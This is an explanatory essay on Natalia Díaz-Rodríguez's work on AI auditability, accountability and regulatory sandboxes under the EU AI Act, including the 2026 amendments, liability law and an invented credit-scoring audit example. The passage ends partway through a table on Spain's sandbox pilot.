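# Natalia Díaz-Rodríguez on auditability, accountability and regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act

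## Who Díaz-Rodríguez is and what the AI Act asks of high-risk systems

Natalia Díaz-Rodríguez is a computer scientist at the University of Granada in Spain who works on explainable AI, the study of methods that show why an AI system gave a particular answer. She is first author of a much-cited 2023 paper on accountability for AI systems that help decide who gets a loan, a job or a university place. She and her five co-authors propose that outsiders should be able to audit such systems, that regulators should oversee tests before release, and that monitoring should continue afterwards, so that an identifiable person or firm answers for the results. They wrote chiefly with the European Union's AI Act in mind, which was then a draft. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its strictest duties short of a ban are for systems put to high-risk uses. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, days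 before most of those duties were due to apply.

Díaz-Rodríguez came to law from engineering. She spent 11 years in Paris, California and the Netherlands before coming to Granada, according to DaSCI (2022), the data science institute shared by the universities of Granada, Jaén and Córdoba. At the Paris engineering school ENSTA, she worked on how robots can reduce their sensor readings to the few quantities they need to act. She is now a Profesora Titular at the University of Granada, a permanent position one rank below full professor, according to her staff page, *Natalia Ana Díaz Rodríguez*. The university's list of her publications includes work on counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have had to be different for a decision to change. It also includes a 2023 paper on credit scoring, which the Act treats as a high-risk use. The paper compares the weight a model gives each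 feature with experts' judgement.

Her research line "IA2" combines the two interests. The name stands for explainable AI as an interface for algorithmic auditing. On *Media*, the press page of her website, Díaz Rodríguez describes its subject as tools for verifying that AI systems are ethical, lawful and respectful of fundamental rights. Explanations usually serve the developer or the person affected by a decision, but in this work they serve an auditor. For instance, if a scoring system relies heavily on postcodes, an explanation can reveal this, and the auditor can ask whether postcode is a proxy for ethnicity.

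*Connecting the Dots in Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Díaz-Rodríguez, Del Ser and colleagues, 2023) explains the wider purpose of such an audit. It connects ethical principles, technical methods and the draft Act, and calls the intended result a "responsible AI system", meaning roughly one that others can audit and for which someone is accountable. Javier Del Ser, of the Basque research centre TECNALIA, contributed equally with Díaz-Rodríguez. The other four authors are the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, Marcos López de Prado of Cornell and the Abu Dhabi research centre ADIA Lab, and two Granada colleagues, Enrique Herrera-Viedma and Francisco Herrera. They wrote the paper between April and June 2023, while the European Parliament was still changing the draft Act.

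### Four levels of risk, seven duties

The Act sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk, with stricter duties at higher levels. It bans uses at the top level. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The second level, high risk, includes exam marking, software that sorts job applications, credit scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery. For limited-risk systems, such as chatbots and deepfake generators, people must be told that they are dealing with a machine or synthetic content. All other uses, such as video games and spam filters, face no new obligations.

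A system can be high-risk under either of two annexes to the Act. Annex III lists eight areas of use: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Annex I lists EU product safety laws. AI that is a product regulated by these laws, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the product needs an outside safety check.

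These boundaries have moved since the paper appeared. Its diagram of the draft Act put emotion recognition at the same risk level as chatbots, but the enacted Act bans emotion recognition at work and in schools and treats it as high-risk in most other settings. The 2026 amendments narrowed the high-risk rules for some products. A component now counts as a safety component only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and industrial machinery is now covered by its own safety law instead of the Act's direct high-risk rules.

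Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act contain most of the requirements for high-risk systems. If a firm sells banks a system that scores loan applicants, the firm is the provider and the banks are the deployers.

- **Article 9, risk management:** the provider must identify the risks of the system and reduce them, and must keep doing so throughout the system's life.
- **Article 10, data:** the data behind the scores must be good enough to limit errors and discrimination.
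- **Article 11, documentation:** the provider must write up the system and its purpose in enough detail for authorities to judge whether it complies.
- **Article 12, logs:** the system must record its activity automatically, so that someone can later trace a result.
- **Article 13, information:** the bank must receive clear instructions, including the system's limits.
- **Article 14, human oversight:** the design must let a person supervise the system and override it.
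- **Article 15, accuracy and security:** the system must perform reliably and withstand faults and attacks.

Before the sale, the provider must also show through a conformity assessment that the system meets these requirements.

The seven articles, 9 to 15, are easy to confuse with the seven requirements for trustworthy AI that an expert group set up by the European Commission named in 2019. Under those requirements, people must keep their freedom to decide and be able to oversee the system. The system must be robust and safe, protect privacy and handle data properly, be transparent, and treat people fairly whatever group they belong to. It should also benefit society and the environment, and someone must be accountable for what it does. The longest part of the 2023 paper discusses these requirements. They overlap with the articles on oversight, robustness, data and transparency, but they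 are guidelines with a checklist for self-assessment, while the articles are law. The articles have no counterpart to environmental wellbeing, cover fairness mainly through data quality, and don't treat accountability separately. Risk management, the subject of the first of the seven articles, is not a separate requirement in the guidelines. A credit scoring system could therefore satisfy all seven articles and still fall short of trustworthy AI as the expert group understood it.

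Articles 9 to 15 kept their numbers when the draft became law. Several other provisions on which the paper relies did not.

| Subject | Draft of 2021 | Act as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory sandboxes (supervised testing schemes) | Article 53 | Article 57 |
| Conformity assessment | Article 43 | Article 43 |
| Post-market monitoring | Article 61 | Article 72 |
| Reports of serious incidents | Article 62 | Article 73 |

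### What applies in December 2026

None of the seven duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems, such as credit scoring and exam marking. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission put forward its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, to simplify the Act. On 16 June 2026 the European Parliament (2026) adopted the text it had agreed with the member states. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July. It postpones the duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the products that Annex I covers.

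The official reason is that many of the national authorities and the technical standards, which tell providers how to comply in practice, were not ready in time. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note that its staff updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one harmonised standard under the Act by October 2026.

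Much of the rest of the Act is in force:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans; a duty to promote AI literacy among staff, which the Omnibus has since softened |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models; rules on notified bodies, the independent organisations that carry out some conformity assessments |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes |
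| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking of synthetic content by generators released before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for each member state to have a regulatory sandbox running |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in Annex I products |

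The articles on conformity assessment, monitoring and incident reports formally apply from the Act's general date of August 2026, because the Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of the high-risk chapter and these articles lie outside them. In practice they apply to almost nothing, since they concern high-risk systems and the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk.

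The delay could have lasting effects because Article 111 exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly. Once the first unit of a model is on the market, later units share the exemption. A credit scoring system that a firm launches in November 2027 and never significantly changes could therefore escape Articles 9 to 15 indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Few firms leave their software unchanged for long, so how many systems stay exempt will depend on what regulators count as a significant change.

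Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels mainly gave itself more time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus left those demands in place. She is largely right about Articles 9 to 15, where the main change is the date they apply. "Cosmetic" is a less fair description of the new ban and the transfer of machinery.

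### Regulate products, not science

The 2023 paper generally supports regulation, provided it applies to products and how they are used. "We should not regulate scientific progress, but rather products and its usage", Díaz-Rodríguez and her co-authors write in their conclusion. Earlier they praise the draft because it "regulates usages rather than models", and add that this is the position they defend. This approach is appealing because the same image classifier may be harmless in a video game and dangerous at a border post. A rule about the classifier itself would be too strict for the first use or too lax for the second.

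They also want the rules to be adaptable, because new high-risk uses can appear that are not on any list, and new kinds of system can appear that do not fit the categories. Their examples from 2023 are general-purpose AI and devices that decode language from brain signals. They want tests to adapt too, because a single benchmark score can hide poor results for a minority group. But they say flexibility must not create exceptions that undermine the rules in force. The Omnibus's ban on "nudification" apps is the sort of response to a new danger that they had in mind. Its postponement is different, because it adapts the law to delays in the law's own standards.

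The boldest claim Díaz-Rodríguez and her co-authors make is that regulation is "a key for consensus". They made it during the dispute of spring 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in large AI experiments and a public statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They thought that people who disagreed about such dangers could still agree on rules for concrete uses. As evidence, they mention social networks, the internet and mobile communications, where they think regulation helped to settle what was acceptable. The argument is short for such a large claim, and social networks are an awkward example because people still argue about them so much. They do report one serious objection, that a law declaring certain risks acceptable does not thereby make AI systems trustworthy or make people trust them. The Act's later history gives some further reason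 for doubt, since the law was itself in dispute by 2026.

The Act as enacted also regulates more than uses. A separate chapter sets duties for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, that apply however the model is used. According to the European Parliament note, the Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Under Article 51, for example, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of computing effort that doesn't depend on use.

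Taken literally, the sentence about "usages rather than models" is incompatible with this chapter, but Díaz-Rodríguez and her co-authors did not hold to it strictly. They later discuss, with evident approval, the Parliament's plan for tailored rules on general-purpose AI, and warn that the consequences of leaving generative models unregulated may be hard to reverse. They also repeat, without objecting, an argument from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, that exempting the developers of general-purpose systems from liability would shift the burden to smaller firms and users. Their own formula also allows the law to regulate products, and a model that a company sells is a product. The enacted Act is best seen as adding a second layer of rules. A bank's credit scoring system remains high-risk because of what it does, whether or not it contains a general-purpose model.

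### Interviews and talks

In December 2022, the newspaper *IDEAL de Granada* ran an interview with Díaz-Rodríguez under the headline that AI products will come with a leaflet, as medicines do. (DaSCI's English notice uses "prospectus", but the Spanish *prospecto* means the leaflet in a medicine box.) The comparison fits Article 13 well, since a deployer needs to know what a system is for and when it is likely to fail. But it covers only part of what she and her co-authors proposed in their 2023 paper. The tests and audits in that paper correspond to the trials and official approval a medicine goes through before anyone reads the leaflet.

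Her other public remarks are closely related to her research. In a press article about young Spanish scientists, Díaz Rodríguez called explainability a means that leads to trustworthy AI, a more modest claim than saying that an explained system is trustworthy. At an event in Granada, she described well-known failures: a Microsoft chatbot that produced racist messages within a day of its release on Twitter, a program that recognised the gender of white men perfectly but did badly with Black women, and Google Photos labelling a young man's picture of his friends as gorillas. She said Google's remedy was to remove gorillas from the search.

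Díaz-Rodríguez's known views on the AI Act come mainly from the 2023 paper, which has six authors and discusses a draft of the law. *Connecting the dots in trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Díaz Rodríguez, Del Ser and colleagues, July 2023), a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, repeats the paper's conclusions in plainer words. Her press page lists nothing about the Act, and she has no known public comments on the enacted law.

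## Making a system auditable so that someone can answer for it

In section 6.1 of the 2023 paper, Díaz-Rodríguez and her co-authors formally define a responsible AI system as one that is auditable and accountable during its design, development and use, according to its specifications and the regulation of its field. Auditability lets others assess the system's algorithms, data and design against stated rules. Accountability makes identifiable people or firms responsible for the system's results, with consequences for them and redress for those harmed.

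An audit checks the system against the law of its sector, general AI law and the specifications of its application. For a credit model, the sector's law includes banking and consumer credit rules, and the general law is the AI Act. The specifications might require a score within five seconds, in which case a model that takes a minute would fail its audit even if it broke no law.

Díaz-Rodríguez and her co-authors argue that an AI system can be auditable without meeting all seven requirements for trustworthy AI. They say responsibility concerns whether decisions are accountable, lawful and ethical, and that the rules for judging this differ by field. They cite the Coalition for Health AI's blueprint for medical AI, which doesn't explicitly list environmental wellbeing or reproducibility among its values. Their position is reasonable because an auditor can only check a system against standards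 that have been set.

Díaz-Rodríguez and her co-authors go too far when they call robustness irrelevant to responsibility. Article 15 of the AI Act requires robustness, so an audit against the Act has to cover it, and they themselves list robustness measures among the things auditability may require. They also relate trustworthy and responsible AI inconsistently. In section 6.1, trustworthy AI is the broader idea and includes responsible AI, but in section 6.2 responsible AI is the more demanding idea, because a responsible system must meet the requirements for trustworthy AI and also obey the law. The formal definition in 6.1 is more usable because it ties the audit to rules that apply to the system being audited.

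### From evidence to liability

In section 6.1, accountability means establishing who is liable for decisions based on a system's output, once an audit has checked that the system complies with the rules. The audit needs evidence, such as records of the training data, test results and explanations of decisions. Much of this evidence exists only if someone planned for it, so the work has to begin at the design stage.

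Díaz-Rodríguez and her co-authors say only that logging from the early design stages can help an audit. A stronger claim is defensible, because some records are impossible to recreate later. If a firm overwrites its training data, or never records who set the score needed for approval, an auditor may be unable to recover that information later.

The survey *Trustworthy AI* (2021) instead derives auditability from accountability. The people behind a system must justify its design and operation, so others must be able to review that justification. The two accounts are compatible because the duty to answer for a system is the reason to keep records, and those records make the duty enforceable.

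### The tools

Traceability comes first among the tools because most of the others depend on it. It means recording a system's data, development and deployment, usually in written documents and automatic logs. Díaz-Rodríguez and her co-authors also recommend provenance tools, which record where data came from and how they changed, and they find blockchains promising for protecting the integrity of training data. A blockchain can expose later tampering, but it can't show that the data were correct when entered.

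Explanations come in two main kinds. Some models are explainable by design, such as a short list of rules that an auditor can read. Post-hoc methods explain an opaque model after training, often by building a simpler model that imitates it. The paper sensibly claims only that such techniques support auditing. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) distinguish auditability from explainability more sharply. They consider a system auditable if an independent assessor can test it against set standards, whether or not anyone can explain its inner workings. Explanations help, but documents, traceable data and access to logs matter too.

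Formal verification proves mathematically that a neural network has some property for every input in a given range, whereas tests cover only the inputs tried. The paper names four such properties. In a credit model, stability and sensitivity concern how much the score changes when an input such as income changes slightly, relevance concerns how much each input contributes to the score, and reachability concerns which scores the network can produce from a given range of inputs. These proofs are useful, but a model with proven stability can still be unfair.

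Díaz-Rodríguez and her co-authors also suggest questionnaires for users. The Muir Trust Scale, common in robotics, measures how predictable, reliable and competent people find a system and how much they trust it overall. This is the weakest of these tools for checking compliance, because a loan officer may well trust a model that discriminates. It is more useful for checking human oversight, since someone who trusts a model too much is unlikely to overrule it.

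Another proposal is that developers make verifiable claims, meaning claims that evidence could prove false. An auditor could check the claim that "last year the model approved men and women with similar incomes and debts at rates within two percentage points of each other," but "our model is fair" is too vague to check.

Redress is a procedure for correcting or reversing an outcome after something has gone wrong, and the authors want it to be accessible, including to vulnerable people. A counterfactual explanation can show a refused applicant what would have changed the decision, and an analysis of disparate impact can show whether the same fault affected a whole group. If the data caused the fault, machine unlearning may help by removing the influence of particular data from the trained model. The authors also say that certification "cannot replace responsibility", so a bank couldn't answer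 a complaint by pointing to a passed audit.

The enacted AI Act covers part of this. Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 86 will give people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, and Article 85 lets anyone complain to the authorities about a breach. Neither article gives people a right to have a decision reversed or to receive compensation.

### An invented credit example

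In this invented example, a bank uses a credit model from a software firm. In one year, 6,000 men and 4,000 women apply for loans, and the model approves 3,600 of the men (60%) and 1,800 of the women (45%). The women's rate divided by the men's is 0.75. At the men's rate, 600 more women would have received loans. In US hiring cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a rough warning sign. EU law sets no fixed threshold, so the auditor has to look further.

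| What the auditor wants to know | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Is there a gap? | Every decision, with its date and model version; each applicant's sex |
| Where does it come from? | The inputs and score for each applicant; explanations of the scores |
| Is it justified? | Repayment histories; tests of the model with and without the disputed input; the written reason for using it |
| Who must correct it? | A log of changes with names and dates; the contract and instructions for use |

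Even the first row takes planning. If the model never receives an applicant's sex, its logs won't contain it, so the bank must be able to link each decision to customer records it keeps elsewhere.

Suppose the auditor makes that link and then sorts the applicants by whether they have worked without a break for three years. The model approves 70% of applicants with an unbroken work record and 20% of the others, and these rates are the same for both sexes. Work history accounts for the entire gap, because 4,800 of the 6,000 men have an unbroken record, compared with 2,000 of the 4,000 women.

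The gap may still be unjustified. Women interrupt their careers to care for children more often than men do. Under EU equality law, a neutral criterion that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage can be indirect discrimination, unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. So the auditor needs to know whether career breaks predict missed payments among people with similar incomes and debts. Repayment histories can show this only in part, because applicants the bank refused had no loan to repay. The provider's tests may help by showing how well the model predicts without the work record. If it predicts almost as well, the provider will find it hard to defend using that record.

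The log of changes then shows who has to act. The provider must change the model if it chose to use work history, but the bank must answer for that choice if it added work history later. Díaz-Rodríguez and her co-authors warn that even a slight modification can make the user of a ready-made system responsible for the consequences. However, the enacted Act generally requires a substantial modification before a deployer takes on the provider's duties.

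A log helps little if it records only a department. Under the EU's code of practice, providers of the most capable general-purpose models should divide responsibility for risk among four roles in advance. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists these as oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The code doesn't cover credit models as such, but a credit firm could adopt the same division.

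### When explanations mislead

*Explaining Credit Risk Scoring through Feature Contribution Alignment with Expert Risk Analysts* (El-Qadi, Trocan and colleagues, 2021) is an early version of Díaz-Rodríguez's 2023 credit-scoring paper. The researchers tried to predict which companies would fail within a year. They used data on roughly 100,000 companies, mostly in France, from Tinubu Square, a French firm that rates companies' credit. They applied SHAP, a method from game theory that divides a prediction among the inputs according to how much each contributed. They then asked four Tinubu analysts to each distribute 100 points among the same inputs.

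The two rankings were very different. The model's most important input was a ratio measuring how well a company uses its assets to generate earnings. The analysts gave it 5 of their 400 points and put more weight on whether a company could pay its short-term debts. SHAP also showed that the model favoured British companies, and an auditor would want to examine that kind of reliance on group membership. The data describe companies, so the study can't show how the method would handle a gap between men and women.

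SHAP couldn't show whether the model or the analysts were right, and the model's results gave little reason to trust it over them. On data from 2013 to 2018, it was 95% accurate but identified only about 15% of the companies that failed, and barely 1% of its warnings were correct. Another model reached 99.6% accuracy without identifying a single failure, because so few companies fail. An auditor who saw only the accuracy figures would have preferred the model that found no failures. El-Qadi and colleagues concluded that explainable models are not enough, and that some consensus between experts and models is also needed. For an audit, their result is better read as a reason to investigate the disagreement, since agreement with experts would not have made the model's warnings any more accurate.

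An explanation can also be designed to mislead. Díaz-Rodríguez and her co-authors call it fairwashing when someone uses an explanation and a fairness measure to create the false impression that a model respects ethical values. They mention LaundryML, a technique that demonstrates the danger by searching for simple models that closely imitate an unfair system but look fair.

In the example of the invented bank, a little cheating can hide most of the gap. Suppose the software firm gives the auditor a simple imitation of its model that agrees with the original on 9,500 of the 10,000 decisions. In the other 500, the imitation approves women whom the real model refused. It then approves 2,300 women in total, or 57.5%, and the ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.96. The firm can still truthfully report 95% agreement. The auditor's best protection is to calculate approval rates from the logs of real decisions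 and use explanations only to investigate any disparities they find.

Honest explanations can also vary with the comparison group. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes an applicant who had recently fallen seriously behind on payments and was using 53% of their available revolving credit, such as credit cards. Compared with a broad sample of applicants who narrowly passed, the missed payments contributed most to the low score. Compared with successful applicants who had similar payment histories and used 27% of their credit on average, the applicant's credit use contributed most. Both explanations are correct, so a lender could pick the more convenient one. Auditors could prevent this by setting the comparison group before they see any results.

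### Liability without an audit

Díaz-Rodríguez and her co-authors use "accountability" in three senses in the 2023 paper. In section 5.8 it means attributing the results of actions based on a system's output, in section 6.1 it means liability, and in the conclusion it means explaining how the system reaches its decisions. A system can be accountable in one sense without being accountable in another. The invented bank might explain that it refused an applicant because of a career break, and trace the use of career breaks to the software firm, without anyone owing the applicant money. Explaining and attributing a decision is nearly impossible without audit evidence, but the law can hold a firm liable even if no one has ever audited it.

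The European Parliament and Council's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), counts software as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to do so. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions.

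Under the directive, a claim comes first and the evidence follows, which is the reverse of the order in section 6.1. Making liability wait for an audit would also be unwise, since a firm could then avoid liability by avoiding auditors. Díaz-Rodríguez et al. (2023) probably didn't intend this, as they note elsewhere that firms in a regulatory sandbox remain liable. The directive still gives manufacturers a good reason to keep records, because a firm without them will struggle to rebut a presumption. But the duty to disclose covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a firm that never kept logs has none to hand over. The AI Act's duty to keep logs would close much of this gap for high-risk systems.

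The directive wouldn't help the women in the credit example, because it doesn't cover refused loans. It provides compensation only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for professional property and data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise says that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand becomes liable for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. A refused applicant would have to rely on equality law, data protection law or ordinary national liability rules.

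Some countries may also be late. Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Until a country adopts the new rules, an injured person can't rely directly on the directive against a private company.

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, might have filled part of the gap by easing claims under national laws that require proof of fault. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presumed that a defendant's fault caused the system's output. These claims could have covered discrimination where national law allowed compensation for it. The directive was closer than the product rules to what Díaz-Rodríguez and her co-authors wanted, because it linked compensation to records of how a high-risk system worked.

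The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. The Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak compared AI firms to the makers of exploding phone chargers, whom people hold liable without calling their products innovative. Her comparison misses the main gap, because the new product rules already cover software that injures someone but leave out financial loss and discrimination. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right MEP, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook, but the Act's fines don't compensate anyone. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission has defended the withdrawal.

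### How far current AI can be audited

Verma and colleagues think AI can be audited only if developers design it to be, and they find that many do not. Developers often treat documentation as slow and optional, and some firms withhold information from outside auditors as a trade secret. Their chapter cites a 2024 study in which the 35 auditors interviewed had plenty of tools, but the tools did not adequately support holding anyone accountable. Auditors also have few agreed measures for judging a dataset or a model, and independent auditors have little protection against lawsuits.

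An audit can sometimes succeed without the developer's help. COMPAS is a commercial program with a secret formula that US courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica compared its scores with what defendants later did. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high-risk about twice as often as white defendants. Its developer disputed the charge of bias. Verma and colleagues present COMPAS as a failure of auditability because outsiders could not examine how it reached its scores, but ProPublica still found the gap from results alone. Auditors need built-in evidence more when they want to know why such a gap exists and who should correct it.

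How hard a system is to audit depends heavily on its type. The invented credit model is one of the easier ones because it makes a yes-or-no decision and stays the same until someone changes it. Systems that keep learning from new data are harder, because last month's audit may no longer describe them. Large language models are hard to audit for a different reason when their developers restrict access and keep the training data private. Verma and colleagues recommend standard documentation and dedicated interfaces for auditors. Without these, a bank that uses such a model to assess loans can log every decision, but it can't show an auditor the training data because it has no access to that data.

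## Testing a high-risk system in a regulatory sandbox

The legal requirements for high-risk systems describe results but mostly don't specify how to measure them. Article 15, for example, requires an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no figure or test. Díaz-Rodríguez and her co-authors conclude that auditors need a test environment with safe, harmonised procedures for checking a system before it reaches the market. They propose the regulatory sandbox, a supervised scheme in which a firm develops and tests a system for a limited time with guidance from the regulator.

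The idea comes from finance. Britain's financial regulator opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2016, so that firms could try new products on a small scale while they learned which rules applied. In *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern (2025) writes that the government's chief scientific adviser, Mark Walport, had based the idea on clinical trials. Financial sandboxes helped firms whose products did not fit the existing rules. The AI Act is a new law written for AI, so the main purpose of its sandboxes is to help firms work out how to comply.

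### The two stages in the 2023 paper

A diagram in the 2023 paper shows the sandbox being used both before and after a system's release. Before release, the firm brings in the system with its technical documentation and records. Testers check it against its technical specifications, general AI law, the law of its sector and ethical principles. For the invented bank's credit model, they would compare approval rates for men and women at this point. The diagram also shows national authorities and notified bodies at this stage. A system that passes then receives its certificates and CE marking and is entered in an EU database.

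After release, the national authority uses logs, usage statistics and performance figures, collected from the deployed system under a monitoring plan, to judge whether the system still complies. If it doesn't, the authority can demand corrections, and it reports serious incidents or continued breaches to the European Commission. Díaz-Rodríguez and her co-authors also want independent bodies to repeat the sandbox assessment periodically during the system's lifetime. Linking sandbox testing to monitoring after release lets the authority compare live results with the earlier test results and see when they diverge.

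Díaz-Rodríguez and her co-authors expect firms in a sandbox to get direct guidance from the authority that will later supervise them. Small firms and startups get priority and should reach the market sooner, which answers the complaint that regulation stifles innovation. A sandbox can also allow "experimenting by derogation", in which the authority sets certain rules aside during the test. In a related arrangement, experimentation by devolution, a national or European framework lets local governments write their own rules in a particular area.

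But they describe sandboxes as "still far from maturity" and leave two problems open. Nobody has yet designed sandboxes whose guidelines allow quick and effective audits of algorithms, or developed high-risk systems and validated them through such audits. The second problem depends heavily on the first, because a developer can't build for an audit whose tests don't exist. The paper describes where audits fit in the life of a system, but it doesn't set out an audit procedure or specify tests, pass marks or time limits for a sandbox. It also reports a concern that there are no proper methods for assessing a system's likely effect on society.

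### Entry is voluntary, and it ends at release

In section 6.1, Díaz-Rodríguez and her co-authors write that the European approach translates into "a required pre-market use of regulatory sandboxes". Article 57 requires each member state to have at least one sandbox running, whether alone, jointly with others or by joining an existing one, but the Act does not require providers to enter one. The claim is also inconsistent with section 6.3, where they write only that the Act recommends sandboxes. "Required" makes more sense as their view of what responsible AI needs than as a description of the law.

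The Act also gives the sandbox only the pre-market half of its role in the diagram. The amended text, in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, provides for development and testing "for a limited time before" a system goes on the market or into service. Once the system is on sale, data no longer go to the sandbox, and separate rules require the provider to collect them.

A firm applies to the national authority to join a sandbox, alone or together with a deployer such as a bank. Article 58 sets out what the Commission's detailed regulation on sandboxes must ensure, including on entry. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 58*, authorities must apply fair and transparent selection criteria and answer within three months. Small firms take part for free, though they may have to pay exceptional costs. Authorities must also "keep up with demand for participation",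 which is hard when each firm gets individual attention.

The firm and the authority then agree on a sandbox plan, which sets out the aims, conditions, methods and timetable. The authority advises on what the law requires and helps to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If the system processes personal data, the data protection authority also takes part. If a significant risk emerges, the firm must reduce it. If it can't, the authority may suspend the test or end it permanently. For example, the authority might end the test of a recruitment tool if no one could stop it from marking down women.

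At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons. On request, it also provides written proof of what the firm completed successfully. The firm can use both documents as evidence in a conformity assessment. Notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must take them "positively into account" to speed up the assessment to a reasonable extent.

This is useful evidence, but Ahern stresses that a sandbox can't give a presumption of conformity, the legal benefit that a firm gets by following a harmonised standard. Some scholars want sandboxes to give this presumption, since otherwise a firm may have to prove the same thing twice. Others fear "risk-washing", in which a firm advertises its time in a sandbox as if a regulator had declared the product safe. Luxembourg plans a middle course, with a sandbox that offers an assurance of compliance but leaves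 certification to notified bodies.

The report also does little for outside accountability, because it becomes public only if both the provider and the authority explicitly agree. Authorities must publish annual reports on their sandboxes, or at least abstracts of them, but a refused loan applicant could not demand to see the test results for a particular credit model.

### How much testing, and how much leeway

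Article 57 sets no minimum amount of testing. A sandbox "may include" tests in real-world conditions, so one country could run trials with real users while another mainly reviews documents and answers legal questions. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *AI regulatory sandboxes* that sandboxes can be physical, digital or a mixture. The Act does not oblige states to supply datasets or computing power, though some may do so to attract applicants. The Act's sandbox is therefore mainly a supervised discussion of compliance, and whether it also becomes the test bed that Díaz-Rodríguez and her co-authors describe will depend on each country.

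Real-world tests have extra conditions, including a testing plan and, in general, the informed consent of the people involved. Providers of Annex III systems can also run such tests outside a sandbox under Article 60, normally for up to six months, which can be extended once. They get less advice and no exit report this way, but it may be quicker. Ahern expects some well-resourced firms to prefer this route, or to pay a private company for a similar service without showing their system to a regulator.

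The leeway is also modest, because the authority does not set any rule aside. A participant that keeps to its plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith faces no administrative fines for infringing the AI Act. But most high-risk duties bind a provider only when it puts a system on the market or into service, which happens after the sandbox. On this reading, the exemption mainly protects firms from fines they were unlikely to face. Ahern prefers a reading in which the relevant parts of the Act do apply during the test. She points out that the exemption removes only the fine, so a participant could still face a declaration that it broke the law.

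Participants may benefit more from protection against fines under other laws. Data protection law, for instance, applies as soon as a developer uses personal data, even in a laboratory. Under the Act, a data protection authority that helped supervise the test and gave guidance on compliance may not fine a participant who acted in good faith. This protection may not fully hold, because another provision states that the Act does not affect the powers of data protection authorities. The Commission or national legislatures could settle the question by specifying which authorities the rule binds.

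The one true exception to the ordinary rules is Article 59, which lets sandbox participants reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose, provided that the system serves a substantial public interest in areas such as health, energy or public administration and that other data would not suffice. A commercial credit model would be unlikely to qualify. The "derogation" in the 2023 paper is therefore much broader than any exception the enacted Act gives most participants.

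Participants remain liable for any damage their tests cause, as in the draft. Critics complain that this will discourage developers from taking part. Ahern suggests that participants could be required to carry insurance, as British law requires for self-driving vehicles. Her proposal is better than an exemption from liability, which would leave people harmed by a test to bear the losses themselves.

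### Spain's pilot

The 2023 paper mentions one practical example, a Spanish pilot then being prepared with the Commission's support. The pilot's legal basis is a royal decree of November 2023, so Spain set the rules for testing compliance with the AI Act before the Act was final. The national AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has the central role, and the agencies for data protection and for medicines and medical devices also take part.

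Spain accepted applications from late December 2024 to 30 January 2025. The degree of innovation or technical complexity counted for 20% of an applicant's score. Of 44 applicants, 12 won a place, and testing opened on 3 April 2025. The organisers wanted a wide spread of high-risk uses, and Ahern lists what they chose:

| Area | Systems in the first group |
|---|---|
| Essential services | A tool for credit rating and solvency; transcription of emergency calls |
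| Biometrics | Digital age verification; facial recognition |
| Employment | Checking applications against job requirements; matching freelancers with projects |
| Critical infrastructure | Early warning of incidents in crowds; cybersecurity for data flows in electricity distribution |
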